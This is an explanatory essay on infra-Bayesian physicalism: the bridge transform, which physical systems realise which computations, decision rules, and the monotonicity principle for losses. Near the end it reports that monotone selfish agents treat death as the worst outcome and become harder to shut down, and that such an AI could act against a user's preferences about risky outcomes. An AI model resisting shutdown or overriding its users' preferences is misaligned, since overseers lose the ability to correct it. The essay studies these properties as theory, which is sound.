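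*Interpreting Quantum Mechanics in Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* says that the use of all maps "doesn't feel fully principled as of now". It adds that its results rely mainly on being able to turn any computational universe into any other, so they might still hold if the definition changed. The 16 separate maps are enough to do this because they include the maps that set each program to a chosen output. But a smaller set of maps is a weaker test, and it could let more contributions into Br(Θ).

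### The rock again

Most accounts of implementation compare a sequence of physical states with a sequence of computational states. The bridge transform instead compares possible physical worlds, and nothing in them has to match a program's intermediate steps. A slip of paper listing the factors of 1591 realises the factoring program, as long as the paper would have listed different numbers if the program had returned them. Realising a program in this sense is closer to containing its result than to carrying out its steps.

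Merge sort and insertion sort are therefore realised together once the agent knows that they always return the same list. Oesterheld's behaviorist proposal had the same difficulty. Infra-Bayesian physicalism can separate the two by adding programs to Γ that return intermediate steps, such as the state of the list after the third step of merge sort. A computer that runs insertion sort might not depend on the output of that program.

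The theory also doesn't require choosing between two readings of the same device. If the display of MacAskill's foreign calculator fixes the sum, it also fixes the sum with its sign reversed, so both programs are realised. Hemmo and Shenker, in *The Multiple-Computations Theorem and the Physics of Singling Out a Computation*, argue that a computing system's interaction with its environment can't single out one of the many computations it implements. This is less of a problem here than for theories that need a single answer, because α can contain facts about any number of programs.

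To find out whether Putnam's rock factors 1591, we ask whether the rock would have been in a different state if the program had returned different factors. On any ordinary physical theory, the rock warms in the sun at the same rate either way. The distribution over its states is therefore the same, so the rock provides no reason to count the program as realised. The clock with a dial and the tape that records every input also fail this test, because neither depends on the output of the program that Putnam's or Chalmers's labels assign to it.

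The rock does realise some programs. Suppose the agent knows the equations for heat flow but hasn't solved them for this rock. The rock's temperature at noon then depends on the output of a program that solves them, so the rock realises that program. This seems acceptable, since it is much weaker than the claim that the rock plays chess.

However, these results depend on Θ. Under a different Θ, the rock could end up in region s₆ if the program returns 43 × 37 and in some other region if it doesn't. The bridge transform would then count the factoring program as realised, and nothing in the transform's definition rules out such a belief. The transform replaces the question of which physical objects run which programs with the question of which joint beliefs about physics and programs an agent should have.

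Filan asked Kosoy whether someone has to specify by hand which physical situations go with which programs. She answered that the agent starts with a simplicity prior over hypotheses with every kind of entanglement, as well as hypotheses with none, and that evidence narrows them down. (Strictly speaking, the agent chooses a policy in advance instead of updating, but its policy can respond to the evidence in much the same way.)

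As a rough example of how this could distinguish a phone from a rock, suppose the agent types 20 yes-or-no problems into a phone and also works out the answers itself. If they all match, the hypothesis that the phone displays the correct answers gains 20 bits of evidence over the hypothesis that the display is random. This outweighs the first hypothesis's extra length if describing the connection between the display and the correct answers takes fewer than 20 bits.

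We can also choose labels for the rock that make 20 of its states match the 20 answers. But an arbitrary list of 20 labels takes about 20 bits to write down, which cancels the gain from matching the answers, and it doesn't predict the twenty-first answer. Aaronson's objection to the waterfall was that whoever chooses the labels does the computing. Here, the labels are part of the hypothesis, so they lower its prior probability.

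This works less well for a program that runs only once. If the agent has a single answer and a single physical trace that matches it, it can't tell from this evidence what the trace would have been if the answer had been different, so it has to rely on its prior and what it knows about similar processes. Kosoy and Appel did not define a simplicity prior for their hypotheses. Kosoy suggested to Filan that one could adapt Solomonoff's construction with programs that consult an oracle, whose unpredictable answers would be the source of Knightian uncertainty.

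The prior also determines whether the theory avoids the added description length of a bridge rule. Kosoy and Appel say that their hypotheses need no bridge rules, because they describe physical states without mentioning the agent's observations or actions. But Θ must still connect the robot's program to its circuit. If the agent can work out from the laws of physics that the circuit computes the program, the connection adds nothing to the length of the hypothesis. If the hypothesis has to state separately that the voltages at a certain pin depend on a certain program, that statement would have to identify the pin and would take about as many bits as a bridge rule. The theory's advantage over AIXI depends on the first case being typical, which has not yet been proved.

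### Is realisation objective?

Kosoy and Appel ask whether there is an objective fact about which computations are realised, and they give reasons on both sides. If Θ gives no weight to universes in which some mathematical fact is false, every α in the transformed belief includes that fact, so it counts as part of the physical world whatever the physical state is. But Θ describes a particular agent's beliefs, so realisation seems subjective too.

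Their second consideration is that the agent is part of the universe. Once it learns the fact, the physical state of its circuits contains the fact. Another agent who knows that the first is rational and reasons in this way must agree that the fact is realised if the first agent learns it. Kosoy and Appel conclude only that realisation may be objective in some sense, and they suggest looking for theorems about when agents of this kind must agree.

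The second consideration doesn't cover every case. Suppose designers build one robot with the factors of 1591 already in its prior and another without them, and both consider a hypothetical universe of only a few drifting atoms. The first robot counts the factoring program as realised there, and the second doesn't. The first robot's circuits don't settle the disagreement, because neither robot exists in that universe. The disagreement may not matter much in practice. Kosoy told Filan that an agent can more or less ignore hypotheses in which it doesn't exist, so the robots disagree only about worlds that neither can affect.

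A false belief causes more trouble. If the designers had built in the claim that 1591 is prime, the first robot would count the test as realised with the output "prime" in every universe. Its circuits would contain the claim, but the second robot would have no reason to accept it as a fact about the program.

A middle position is that realisation is relative to Θ but not arbitrary. *Computation in Context* (2024) argues similarly that, even if every physical system implements every computation in some sense, context supplies a specific way of regarding a system, and relative to that, the claim that the system implements a particular computation is far from trivial. Θ plays a similar role in infra-Bayesian physicalism. Given Θ, the bridge transform leaves no further choice of labels, and most programs whose outputs the agent doesn't know could turn out to be unrealised. Θ differs from a way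 of regarding a system in that its predictions can be wrong.

The amount of disagreement that remains matters in practice when one agent acts for another. In this theory, an agent's losses depend on which computations the world runs. If a person gives their loss function to a machine that has different beliefs about programs, the two could apply the same function to the same physical world and still disagree about how good that world is.

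## How does an agent with beliefs about computations compare policies?

The bridge transform gives an agent a belief about which programs the world runs. To choose between policies, the agent also has to find itself among those programs, work out what each policy would change, and have preferences about computations.

### Where does the agent's own code run?

Let *G* be the agent's source code and *G*(*h*) the action it returns after history *h*. A hypothetical world may realise *G* on some histories and not on others. The agent locates itself in that world by working out which histories these are. Suppose a warehouse contains two identical robots, one that has been through "forward, bright" and one that has been through "forward, dark". The world then realises the code on both histories, and the agent's policy specifies an action for each. Even if there were 1,024 robots, the agent wouldn't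 need an extra 10 bits to state which one it is.

This also lets the agent treat its own existence as evidence, which AIXI can't do. Suppose the two theories that predict a robot's readings equally well but disagree about its factory have equal prior probability. The factory exists with probability 0.9 under the first theory and 0.001 under the second. A certain action reduces loss by 1 unit if the first theory is true and increases it by 100 units if the second is true, but only in worlds where the robot exists to take it. The expected reduction is 0.5 × 0.9 × 1 = 0.45 and the expected increase is 0.5 × 0.001 × 100 = 0.05, so the robot takes the action. *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* (2025), a later account of infra-Bayesian physicalism, says that the source code has more influence under hypotheses that are more likely to contain it.

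In later notes, Kosoy says that a person, who doesn't know their own source code, can still use the theory by following a procedure that refers to its own text and uses that person's prior and losses. *G* is then the procedure, not the person's brain. This seems to work, but it narrows what the person controls, because a twin who decides by habit doesn't run the procedure. Kosoy also points out that more than one program can fit the description "applies the theory to its own text", so the theory may recommend more than one policy.

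### Naive and fair counterfactuals

To evaluate a policy, the agent supposes that its code follows that policy. As with the locked door, it keeps only the members of its belief that are consistent with the supposition. The *naive counterfactual* requires the code to follow the policy on every history, much as updateless decision theory does.

This causes trouble when someone runs the code with false memories. Suppose a robot can press a test button that lights a lamp, and must then take the left or the right door. In an ordinary world, it presses the button and the lamp turns green, which means the left door is safe. Going left then causes no loss, and going right causes a loss of 10. In another world, a prankster runs the robot's program only once, on the stored history "press, green". Nobody ran the program at the start of that history, so it never chose to press the button. If the program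 returns "left", the prankster causes a loss of 30, and if it returns "right", he does nothing. The robot gives each world a probability of 1/2.

| Counterfactual | Response to "press, green" | Loss in ordinary world | Loss in prankster's world | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | Left | 0 | 30 | 15 |
| Naive | Right | 10 | 0 | 5 |
| Fair | Left | 0 | 30 | 15 |
| Fair | Right | 10 | 30 | 20 |

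With naive counterfactuals, the robot goes right and ignores the lamp. Further tests wouldn't help, because the prankster can store their results too. Even a 1 in 3,000 probability of the prankster's world is enough to change the robot's choice if he causes a loss of 30,000. Kosoy told Filan that an agent reasoning this way can't rely on its memory and so can never learn anything with certainty.

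The *fair counterfactual* requires the code to follow the policy on a history only if the world realises every earlier action in it, and each is the action the history records. "Press, green" fails this condition in the prankster's world, because nothing there fixes what the program does at the start. The robot therefore treats the copy's response as outside its control and assumes the worst, a loss of 30, whichever policy it is evaluating. The prankster's world therefore no longer affects the comparison, and the robot goes left.

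The second condition concerns the computer that Kosoy and Appel assume the agent can use for calculations. Any program output recorded in the history must match what that program really returns. If the robot asks for 7 × 9 and its memory contains the answer 42, the robot doesn't count its response to that history as part of its policy.

Neither condition requires physical continuity. If someone switches the robot off for a year and it then resumes from the same point, its history still qualifies. The conditions also don't require the readings to come from a real camera. If someone runs the program from the beginning and feeds it invented readings one at a time, every step is realised, so that history qualifies too. This matters for Newcomb's problem, because a predictor's simulation can count as a place where the agent's decision takes effect.

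The agent can therefore represent tampering with its memory, which AIXI can't. It doesn't plan what to do after the tampering, but it can plan to prevent it, because the loss includes the damage that a copy with false memories might do, and the agent's earlier, genuine actions can make such a copy less likely.

Kosoy and Appel call the fair definition tentative. Their only result in its favor is that a policy's evaluation doesn't depend on what the policy does after histories that are impossible under it. For example, if the policy starts with "forward", its response to a history that starts with "reverse" doesn't affect its evaluation.

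### Losses that refer to computations

The agent also needs a loss function, but it can't define one on physical states because each hypothesis has its own set of states. An agent that wants paperclips might start with a theory of solid objects and later adopt a theory of quantum fields, which has no variable for paperclips. Researchers call this an *ontological crisis*.

Each hypothesis could include a translation from its physical states to paperclips, but this translation is another bridge rule and has the same problems. Once a hypothesis contains a definition of paperclips, for example, it takes few extra bits to add that the fine-structure constant doubles if all paperclips are red. This is the same problem as in the example of the towel over the camera, except that it involves the agent's values instead of its observations.

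Kosoy and Appel instead let the loss *L*(*y*, α) depend only on what programs return and which of these facts the physical world contains. An agent that wants paperclips needs some theory of physics in which it can define them. It then wants the world to realise computations in which that theory's laws produce many paperclips. If the agent's own physical theory changes, the set Φ changes, but the loss function still refers to the same programs. The bridge transform determines whether the new hypothesis realises them.

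This also applies to Soares's diamond maximizer, which had to find carbon atoms inside whatever program predicted its observations. The designers can define diamond in terms of classical chemistry or quantum mechanics. The two definitions may agree in our universe but disagree in others, and Kosoy and Appel consider the choice between them a matter of definition.

The definition has a more serious problem if its theory is only approximately true. Suppose the theory's program gives an atom's position to ten decimal places, but the real atom matches only the first five. The world then doesn't realise the program's full output. The designers could use a program that rounds to five places, but the agent would also have to believe that this program and the correct physics always agree to that precision. The loss function therefore still works after a change of theory only if the agent has the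 right beliefs about how the old theory relates to the new one. Kosoy and Appel also leave open what to do when the defining theory is random.

It also follows that a simulation of a thing is as valuable to the agent as the thing itself. Filan asked about a classical world with a computer that simulates quantum physics, and a quantum world with a computer that simulates classical physics. Kosoy agreed that the agent's loss function can't really distinguish the two worlds. This may seem like a defect to someone who wants real trees, but it may appeal to anyone who doubts that real and simulated trees are deeply different.

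An advantage of defining loss on computations is that every agent's loss function has the same kind of input. A person and a machine have different sensors and motors, so a loss defined on the person's observations has no direct meaning for the machine, but both can evaluate a loss defined on computations.

### A selfish agent with two steps

A selfish agent cares only about its own history. Suppose a robot acts, gets one reading and acts again. With two actions and two readings, there are eight complete histories, which Kosoy and Appel call *destinies*. An ordinary Cartesian loss function gives each one a number:

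| First action | Reading | Loss if it then goes forward | Loss if it then turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward | Bright | 0 | 2 |
| Forward | Dark | 9 | 4 |
| Turn | Bright | 1 | 3 |
| Turn | Dark | 7 | 5 |

To convert this into a loss on computations, we list the histories that the world realises, each ending in an action. Call this list *X*. The loss is

$$L_{\text{self}}(y,\alpha)=\min_{h\in X}\;\max_{d\text{ extends }h}L(d)$$

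For each realised history, we take the worst destiny that could follow it. We then choose the history for which this number is lowest.

Suppose the robot goes forward, gets a dark reading and turns. *X* contains the history "forward" and the complete history "forward, dark, turn". The worst destiny after "forward" has a loss of 9. The complete history has no other continuation, so its loss is 4. The minimum of the two losses is 4, as in the Cartesian table.

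If something destroys the robot after it goes forward, *X* contains only "forward", and the loss is 9. If something destroys it after it turns, the loss is 7, the highest in the last two rows. If the world realises both "forward, bright, forward" and "forward, dark, turn", perhaps because it contains two robots, the loss is 0, because it depends only on the better history. Realising more of these histories therefore never raises the loss, which is what the monotonicity principle of the first version requires.

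### An agent that cares about gliders

The same method works for an agent whose preferences don't mention itself. Kosoy and Appel's example is an agent that wants gliders in Conway's Game of Life. A *glider* is a pattern of five live cells that moves one cell diagonally every four steps. The agent could live outside the game, for example in our universe, where a laptop can run the game.

The relevant programs take a patch of cells and return the state of the central cell some number of steps later. One step requires a patch of 3 × 3 cells, and two steps require 5 × 5. A piece of the game's history counts as realised only if it meets two conditions. First, for each cell it includes, it must include all the earlier cells that could have affected that cell. Second, the world must realise the programs that compute the later cells from the earlier ones, with the outputs that the piece of history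 contains.

For one cell at step 2, the piece must also include 9 cells at step 1 and 25 at the start, for a total of 35 cells. The world must realise the two-step program on the 25 starting cells and the one-step program on ten 3 × 3 patches, nine at the start and one at step 1. The total is 11 computations, or fewer if some of the patches are identical.

The loss again combines the best realised piece with its worst continuation:

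$$L_{\text{Life}}(\alpha)=\min_{(C,h)}\;\max_{g\text{ extends }h}L(g)$$

*C* is a finite set of cells at particular times, *h* gives their states, and *g* is a complete history of the infinite grid. Suppose *L* is 10 minus the number of gliders, with a minimum of 0. If a realised piece contains three gliders, the worst continuation adds none, so its loss is 7. If the world also realises a piece with five gliders, the loss falls to 5.

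The definition has one loophole. Cells at the start have no earlier cells, so the agent could imagine a starting grid full of gliders without the world running anything. The loss function can avoid this by counting a glider only after it has moved. A glider fits in a 3 × 3 square, so four steps of movement require the world to run the game on 9 + 25 + 49 + 81 + 121 = 285 cells.

### The expected loss of a policy

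The agent can now evaluate a policy π. It applies the bridge transform to each hypothesis and mixes the results using its prior. From this set it keeps the contributions θ that give weight only to pairs (*y*, α) in which its code follows π, in the fair sense. The policy's loss is the worst expected loss among them:

$$L_{\text{pol}}(\pi)=\max_{\theta}\sum_{y,\alpha}\theta(y,\alpha)\,L(y,\alpha)$$

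The agent chooses a policy that minimizes this number. The averages in the table for the prankster follow the same pattern. They weight the two worlds by the prior, and the loss of 30 comes from taking the maximum when the robot doesn't control the copy's response.

Kosoy and Appel also use the formula to define an intelligence score for any program *G*. Let *G*\* be the policy that *G* actually follows, and let ξ be a probability distribution over policies, which serves as a baseline. The *physicalist intelligence* of *G* is

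$$g(G)=-\log_2\Pr_{\pi\sim\xi}\big[L_{\text{pol}}(\pi)\le L_{\text{pol}}(G^{*})\big]$$

The expression inside the brackets is the event that a policy drawn from the baseline does at least as well as *G*. The score is 10 bits if this happens once in 1,024 draws, and 1 bit if it happens in half of them.

The score depends on the choice of prior, loss function, baseline and counterfactuals. The wheeled robot's policy for its first three actions has 43 entries, one for each possible history, and each entry can be any of three actions. Only 1 + 2 + 4 = 7 of these histories can occur under any one policy. With fair counterfactuals, every policy that matches the robot's on those seven entries does equally well. If the baseline gives every policy the same probability, a policy drawn from it does equally well with probability at least 1/3⁷ = 1/2,187, so the score can't exceed about 11 bits. With naive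 counterfactuals, all 43 entries could matter, which raises the limit to about 68 bits.

Kosoy and Appel suggest a simplicity prior as the baseline. A policy with an *n*-bit description then has a probability of about 2⁻ⁿ, so its score can't be much higher than *n*. The theory has no perfect agent like AIXI, because no program has an infinite score and the definition doesn't apply to an agent that isn't a program. They expect that, once the theory covers infinite time, they can prove that programs with arbitrarily high scores exist. Such a program would refer to its own text and search all policies for one that is nearly the best.

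An observer can score any program, including an agent that doesn't use the theory. The observer needs the agent's source code, but the agent doesn't need access to it. The score measures how well the agent does under a prior and a loss function that the observer supplies. Unlike the belief interpretations of Virgo and colleagues, it doesn't show what the agent believes.

### When the theory agrees with the Cartesian one

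A theory without a built-in boundary between agent and environment should still give the usual answers when there is one. Kosoy and Appel prove that their theory does this for selfish agents, under certain conditions. They convert a Cartesian environment into a joint belief about programs and physics. The programs are the agent's responses to each possible history, and the physical states are the destinies. The agent has complete Knightian uncertainty about its own responses.

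The main condition is that the environment is *causal*, meaning that each reading depends only on the history so far and not on what the agent would have done after some other history. The environment's predictions about the agent's computer must also be correct. The bridge transform then realises exactly the agent's responses to the histories that occur, and every policy has the same expected loss in both theories. The result also holds for an agent with Knightian uncertainty about which causal environment it is in.

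In the two-step example, suppose the reading after "forward" is dark with probability 0.3. Consider the policy that goes forward, then goes forward again if the reading is bright and turns if it is dark. Its Cartesian expected loss is 0.7 × 0 + 0.3 × 4 = 1.2. In the physicalist version, the world realises "forward, bright, forward" with weight 0.7 and "forward, dark, turn" with weight 0.3. The selfish loss of each sequence is its number in the table, so the total is again 1.2.

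A second theorem allows the agent's computer to run other programs, as long as their outputs don't depend on the agent's policy. A program that multiplies 7 by 9 meets this condition, but a copy of the agent's code doesn't. If the agent simulates itself, the simulation counts as one of the agent's experiences under the physicalist theory but not under the Cartesian theory.

The theorems compare losses within a given hypothesis, but the two kinds of agent may give that hypothesis very different prior probabilities. The conversion uses the agent's source code, which is long if the agent is highly intelligent, so Kosoy and Appel conclude that intelligent physicalist agents give little prior weight to a real Cartesian boundary. The reverse conversion also uses the source code, so intelligent Cartesian agents give little prior weight to physicalism.

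### Why a predictor breaks the agreement

Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes is not causal, because the contents of the second box depend on what the agent would do if it saw both boxes full. Suppose the predictor runs the agent's code with the sight of two full boxes as input and records the result. As before, the predictor acts on the correct prediction 99% of the time, and the agent takes both boxes if the second one is empty. The agent's loss is $1,001,000 minus its winnings.

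The agent's Cartesian expected loss is then $10,990 if its policy is to take one full box and $990,000 if it is to take both, so the agent should take one.

The selfish physicalist loss gives a different answer because the world always realises the simulated history as well as the real one. If the policy is to take both boxes, the simulation contains the history "both full, take both", which has a loss of 0. This is the best realised history even when the real agent finds an empty box.

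| Policy when both boxes are full | Cartesian expected loss | Selfish physicalist loss |
|---|---|---|
| Take one | $10,990 | $1,000 |
| Take both | $990,000 | $0 |

An agent with this loss function takes both boxes and usually leaves with $1,000. The fault is in the loss function, since the counterfactuals correctly link the simulation to the agent's decision. An agent that cared about the money in the real boxes would take only one box. *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* describes physicalist agents as using functional decision theory.

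Kosoy and Appel call the disagreement an artifact and suggest two ways to remove it. One is to use a loss function that counts only copies outside simulations. The other is to extend the agent's destiny to include a later step in which it spends the money, and to make the loss depend on that step. If the predictor ends its simulation before then, the formula gives the simulated history the worst continuation. The real agent's history is then the best one, so the formula gives the Cartesian answer. This second repair fails if the simulation runs long enough for the simulated agent to spend the money.

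### How far have learning guarantees come?

An agent that chooses the best policy under its prior may still do badly in the actual world. In learning theory, an agent's *regret* is the extra loss it suffers because it didn't know the truth from the start. A *regret bound* is a proven upper limit on regret.

Kosoy and Appel's first paper contains no regret bounds, but Kosoy told Filan that some simple ones seemed provable. If an agent can do an experiment that reveals which universe it is in, with almost no loss, it should do about as well as if it had known this from the start. The same should hold for a program that the agent can run without loss. The robot's test button is an experiment of this kind. Proving such a bound requires fair counterfactuals, because with naive ones the prankster makes the test useless.

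Most experiments on the physical world have consequences. A robot that jumps off a cliff to test whether it can survive the fall can't undo the jump. In her later notes, Kosoy concludes that learning about the physical universe is impossible in general because of such *traps*. She thinks an agent can learn about mathematics, because running a program usually doesn't destroy anything. An agent that learns enough mathematics can work out which plan is best according to its prior about physics, even if that prior is wrong.

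Her proposed agent has a simulator, a learner and a controller. During training, the learner asks the simulator to run programs and studies the results, without any observations from outside. It then writes a program for the controller, which deals with the outside world. Training can last for different lengths of time τ, and the learner should do well on average over all lengths below *N*. With simplified symbols, her condition is

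$$\sum_{\tau<N}\ell_\tau\;\le\;\sum_{\tau<N}\Big(\ell^{*}_\tau+e_\tau\,\varepsilon(\Theta,N)\Big)$$

Here ℓ is the learner's expected loss, ℓ\* is the lowest expected loss that any policy could achieve after the same amount of training, and ε is the permitted regret, which should approach zero as *N* grows. Θ is a hypothesis about mathematics alone. The factor *e* is the upper probability that the world contains a copy of the agent that has followed its procedure so far. The limit on total regret shrinks with *e*, so the agent can't meet the condition just by being unlikely to exist. If *N* is 1,000 and ε is 0.01, the total regret can be at most 10 when the agent certainly exists, and at most 1 when *e* is 0.1.

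The learner must be allowed to choose at random. Otherwise, a worst-case environment could behave normally except in the instances that the learner will examine. But random choice helps only if the learner can ignore unlikely outcomes, and with enough copies of the agent, some copy will get one. Kosoy's definition of ℓ therefore does not count a high loss against a policy that is very similar to one with a low loss.

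The condition also ignores the side effects of running programs in the simulator. This is a substantial concession because the theory assigns losses to computations. If the learner simulates a person in pain to find out what a plan would do, the world has realised that computation. *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* acknowledges that an agent worried about harming simulated minds may be unable to learn, and suggests making it unconcerned about what happens on one trusted computer. Kosoy argues that without outside observations, a program in training is unlikely to learn to attack other computers, but this argument doesn't address harm to the simulated person.

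Kosoy's notes define successful learning but don't prove that any particular algorithm achieves it. The 2025 account calls the missing connection to learning theory the biggest hole in infra-Bayesian physicalism. According to that account, researchers still have to define a form of physicalist regret that agents can keep low, and then prove bounds on it.

Infra-Bayesian learning theory has gone further for agents with a Cartesian boundary. *New Paper Infra-Bayesian Decision-Estimation Theory* announces regret bounds for reinforcement learning and for *bandits*, in which an agent repeatedly chooses among options with unknown payoffs. The announced paper, whose first author is Appel, extends a very general theory of regret to agents with Knightian uncertainty, though with somewhat looser bounds. *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism* covers bounds for decision processes in which a set of probability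 distributions, rather than one, describes each action's possible outcomes. An agent in these problems knows from the start which events are its actions and observations, but a physicalist agent has to infer from its hypotheses where its code runs. A proof about the physicalist agent's regret would also have to cover mistakes in that inference.

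## Must the agent prefer that more computations run?

A physicalist agent's losses can refer to any program, so a designer might want to build an agent that tries to keep a certain program from running, such as a detailed simulation of a person in pain. In the first version of infra-Bayesian physicalism, agents can want a program to run or be indifferent to it, but they can't want it not to run. Kosoy told Filan that this was the weirdest and most controversial part of the theory. The restriction comes from the bridge transform. A 2025 revision of the transform removes the restriction but introduces a drawback.

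### Why the agent can't rule a program out

The bridge transform can make the agent certain that the world runs a program but never that it doesn't, because a more detailed description of the world could still reveal the program. Suppose a hypothesis describes a closed laptop only as a gray box, which looks the same whatever a program S returns. A finer hypothesis also describes the laptop's memory, where one bit always equals the output of S. The finer hypothesis keeps everything in the coarse one, but under it the world runs S. If the coarse hypothesis had made the agent certain that S wasn't running, the added detail would have contradicted that conclusion.

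Kosoy and Appel's *Infra-Bayesian physicalism* therefore asks that more detail only ever narrow the agent's beliefs about which computations are realised. Let *t* be the map that takes each detailed physical state to the coarse state it belongs to. For the laptop, *t* takes both memory states to "gray box". Writing *t*(Θ) for the belief that remains after the agent forgets the detail, they prove that

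$$t(\mathrm{Br}(\Theta))\subseteq \mathrm{Br}(t(\Theta))$$

On the left, the agent applies the transform to the detailed belief and then forgets the detail, while on the right it forgets the detail first. Anything possible on the left must also be possible on the right. S is running in the laptop on the left, so the right must allow for that too. A coarse description sets no limit on what it leaves out, so the agent must allow for every program. Kosoy told Filan that even a description in terms of quantum fields might omit something smaller that encodes many suffering humans.

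A similar rule covers beliefs that become narrower without any new detail. If Θ₁ ⊆ Θ₂, then Br(Θ₁) ⊆ Br(Θ₂).

Br(Θ) also has a property called *downward closure*. Suppose a contribution in Br(Θ) gives some weight to the triple (*y*, α, *x*), where α is the set of computational universes that the physical world leaves possible. Then the agent may move any of that weight to (*y*, α′, *x*) and stay within Br(Θ), as long as

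$$y\in\alpha'\subseteq\alpha$$

The smaller set α′ leaves fewer universes possible than α, so the world fixes more facts about programs. The definition of the transform allows weight to move from α to α′. The transform changes the outputs of programs, discards any weight that contradicts α, and checks that the rest lies within Θ. Any change consistent with α′ is also consistent with α, so moving weight to α′ can only reduce the weight left to check. Θ already contains every contribution with reduced weights, so the new contribution passes. In the extreme case, α′ contains only *y*, and the world runs every program on the list.

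### From beliefs to preferences

Suppose an agent decides once whether to leave a computer on. If the agent leaves it on, the screen shows the one-bit output of S, which here simulates a person in pain. If the agent switches it off, the screen is blank. The agent has complete Knightian uncertainty about what S returns. The agent's loss is 10 if the world runs S and 0 otherwise.

Leaving the computer on gives a loss of 10, because the screen reveals the output. Switching it off also gives a loss of 10. A blank screen fits either output, so on its own it would give a loss of 0. But the agent judges each option by its worst case, and by downward closure its belief includes the possibility that something else in the world fixes the output of S. The agent therefore has no reason to switch the computer off. An agent that wanted S to run would expect a loss of 0 with the computer on and 10 with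 it off, so it would leave the computer on.

The same happens with any loss function *L*. Let *L*<sub>max</sub> be the highest loss the agent could suffer if the world fixed at least the facts in α:

$$L_{\max}(y,\alpha)=\max_{y\in\alpha'\subseteq\alpha}L(y,\alpha')$$

Kosoy and Appel prove that *L* and *L*<sub>max</sub> have the same worst expected loss under any downward-closed belief. When α gets larger, the maximum covers more sets, so *L*<sub>max</sub> can't fall. It therefore always satisfies the *monotonicity principle*:

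$$\alpha'\subseteq\alpha\;\Rightarrow\; L(y,\alpha')\le L(y,\alpha)$$

The loss never rises when the world determines more facts about programs. Kosoy and Appel conclude that they might as well require this of every loss function from the start.

### The red room and the green room

In reply to a reader who asked for an explanation without symbols, Kosoy described a selfish agent that can have only two experiences, being in a red room and being in a green room. It has no memory, so it can't experience going from one to the other. The world may run the agent's program on the input "red room", on "green room", on both or on neither. Ignoring more complicated relations between the two outputs, the principle requires

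$$L(\text{none})\ge L(\text{red})\ge L(\text{both}),\qquad L(\text{none})\ge L(\text{green})\ge L(\text{both})$$

"None" must be the worst case and "both" the best, but the agent may prefer either room to the other. The table gives two loss functions that satisfy the inequalities and one that doesn't, whose *L*<sub>max</sub> is in the last column.

| Rooms experienced | Better room counts | Both rooms count | Dislikes green | *L*<sub>max</sub> of "dislikes green" |
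|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 10 | 5 | 9 |
| Red only | 2 | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| Green only | 9 | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| Both | 2 | 1 | 6 | 6 |

In the first loss function, only the better experience matters, as in the selfish loss that Kosoy and Appel construct. In the second, red reduces the loss by 8 and green by 1, so both together leave a loss of 1. Kosoy considers the first approach less extreme in some sense, but she says that losses are subjective and that the agent may have any loss that obeys the principle.

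The agent in the third column would rather experience nothing than be in the green room. Under the original transform, shown in the last column, "Red only" rises from 2 to 6 because the agent can't rule out that it is also in a green room somewhere. "None" rises to 9 because the green room might be the only one it experiences. So the agent no longer prefers experiencing nothing to being in the green room.

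### No world is worse than none

If we hold the outputs of programs fixed, the loss is highest when the world realises no computations. Death is therefore the worst outcome for a selfish agent, and an extra copy of it never makes things worse. Kosoy and Appel note that this makes it harder to get a selfish agent to shut down. For an agent that cares about other things, the worst outcome is the destruction of everything that matters to it. Creating another world with no causal connection to this one can never be bad overall, no matter how its inhabitants fare.

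Humans don't seem to always prefer that more computations run. Many people would say that a world containing nothing but torture is worse than an empty one. Filan gave the example of one program that is a happy person and another that is a person who wishes they didn't exist. Kosoy confirmed that the agent can't want the first to run and the second not to.

Kosoy and Appel argue that this might do little harm in practice. They imagine an AI that learns a user's preferences about a cellular automaton, such as the Game of Life, and then acts on a monotone version of them. It could choose wrongly between destroying everything and an even worse future, but something would already have gone terribly wrong if it faced that choice. It could also create several disconnected worlds, some good and some bad, though it would usually have no incentive to. They mention one exception, in which an AI serves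 several users and makes a separate world for each, so that Alice's world might contain atrocities against Bob.

The error can also affect ordinary risks, which weakens the first of these reassurances. Suppose that settling a distant planet leads to a good society with probability 0.9 and to a terrible one with probability 0.1. A user assigns a loss of 0 to the good society, 50 to an empty planet and 1,000 to the terrible society. Settling then has an expected loss of 100, so the user would leave the planet empty. A monotone agent can't assign the terrible society a higher loss than the empty planet. If it keeps the empty planet's loss at 50, settling has an expected loss of at most 5, so it settles. If it instead raises the empty planet's loss to 1,000, settling still has an expected loss of only 100, so it settles in that case too.

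### Four ways to respond

Kosoy and Appel offered four responses in 2021. In a review about a year later, Kosoy still called the conflict with human preferences the strongest objection to the theory and wrote that every solution she knew required "biting a strange philosophical bullet".

The response they found most plausible is that perfect physicalists must obey the principle, but humans aren't perfect physicalists. Our ancestors didn't need to be, and people took many centuries to stop seeing human minds as metaphysically special. Describing human preferences may then require a theory of Cartesian agents in a physicalist universe. Such a theory might, for example, predict which of several copies "I" will experience being.

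A commenter on *Infra-Bayesian physicalism* tentatively suggests that a preference for not existing could be a side effect of how we evolved. On this account, evolution gave us very strong motives to avoid certain kinds of suffering because they usually went with poor chances of leaving descendants. Those motives would not have had this side effect if evolution could have built brains with unlimited computing power. Even if this is right, it explains preferences about one's own life better than objections to a distant world full of strangers in pain. People can also object to such a world while believing that minds are entirely physical.

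Another response appeals to the agent's uncertainty about what follows death. The agent has never died before, so if it is open-minded, it gives some probability to an afterlife. Suppose that ceasing to exist has a loss of 10, constant pain has a loss of 9.5, and the agent gives a probability of 0.1 to a pleasant afterlife with a loss of 0. Death then has an expected loss of 9, so the agent prefers it to constant pain, even though the loss function obeys the principle. A human might share this preference, but few humans would recognize the agent's reason for it. The preference would vanish if the agent became certain that there was no afterlife, whereas the usual objection to a world of torture doesn't depend on what happens to its inhabitants afterwards.

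We could also accept the principle and its consequences, though Kosoy and Appel ranked this option last. They defend the bridge transform mainly by its mathematical properties, which seem a weak reason to welcome every possible world.

The remaining response is that the formalism is flawed. Kosoy and Appel considered a "cheap way to escape monotonicity", keeping only the contributions in which the world fixes as few facts as possible. They set it aside because it breaks the rules about refinement, which they expected to damage the agent's ability to learn. Kosoy later returned to this idea.

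### Computationalist hypotheses

Ogren published *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* in April 2025 and credits Kosoy with all of the mathematics. The paper begins with the question of which beliefs about realised computations make sense. Such a belief is a set Λ of contributions over pairs (*y*, α), with no physical states. As usual, Λ contains the limits and weighted averages of its members, and every contribution obtained by lowering a member's weights. Ogren calls Λ a *computationalist hypothesis* if it also meets two conditions.

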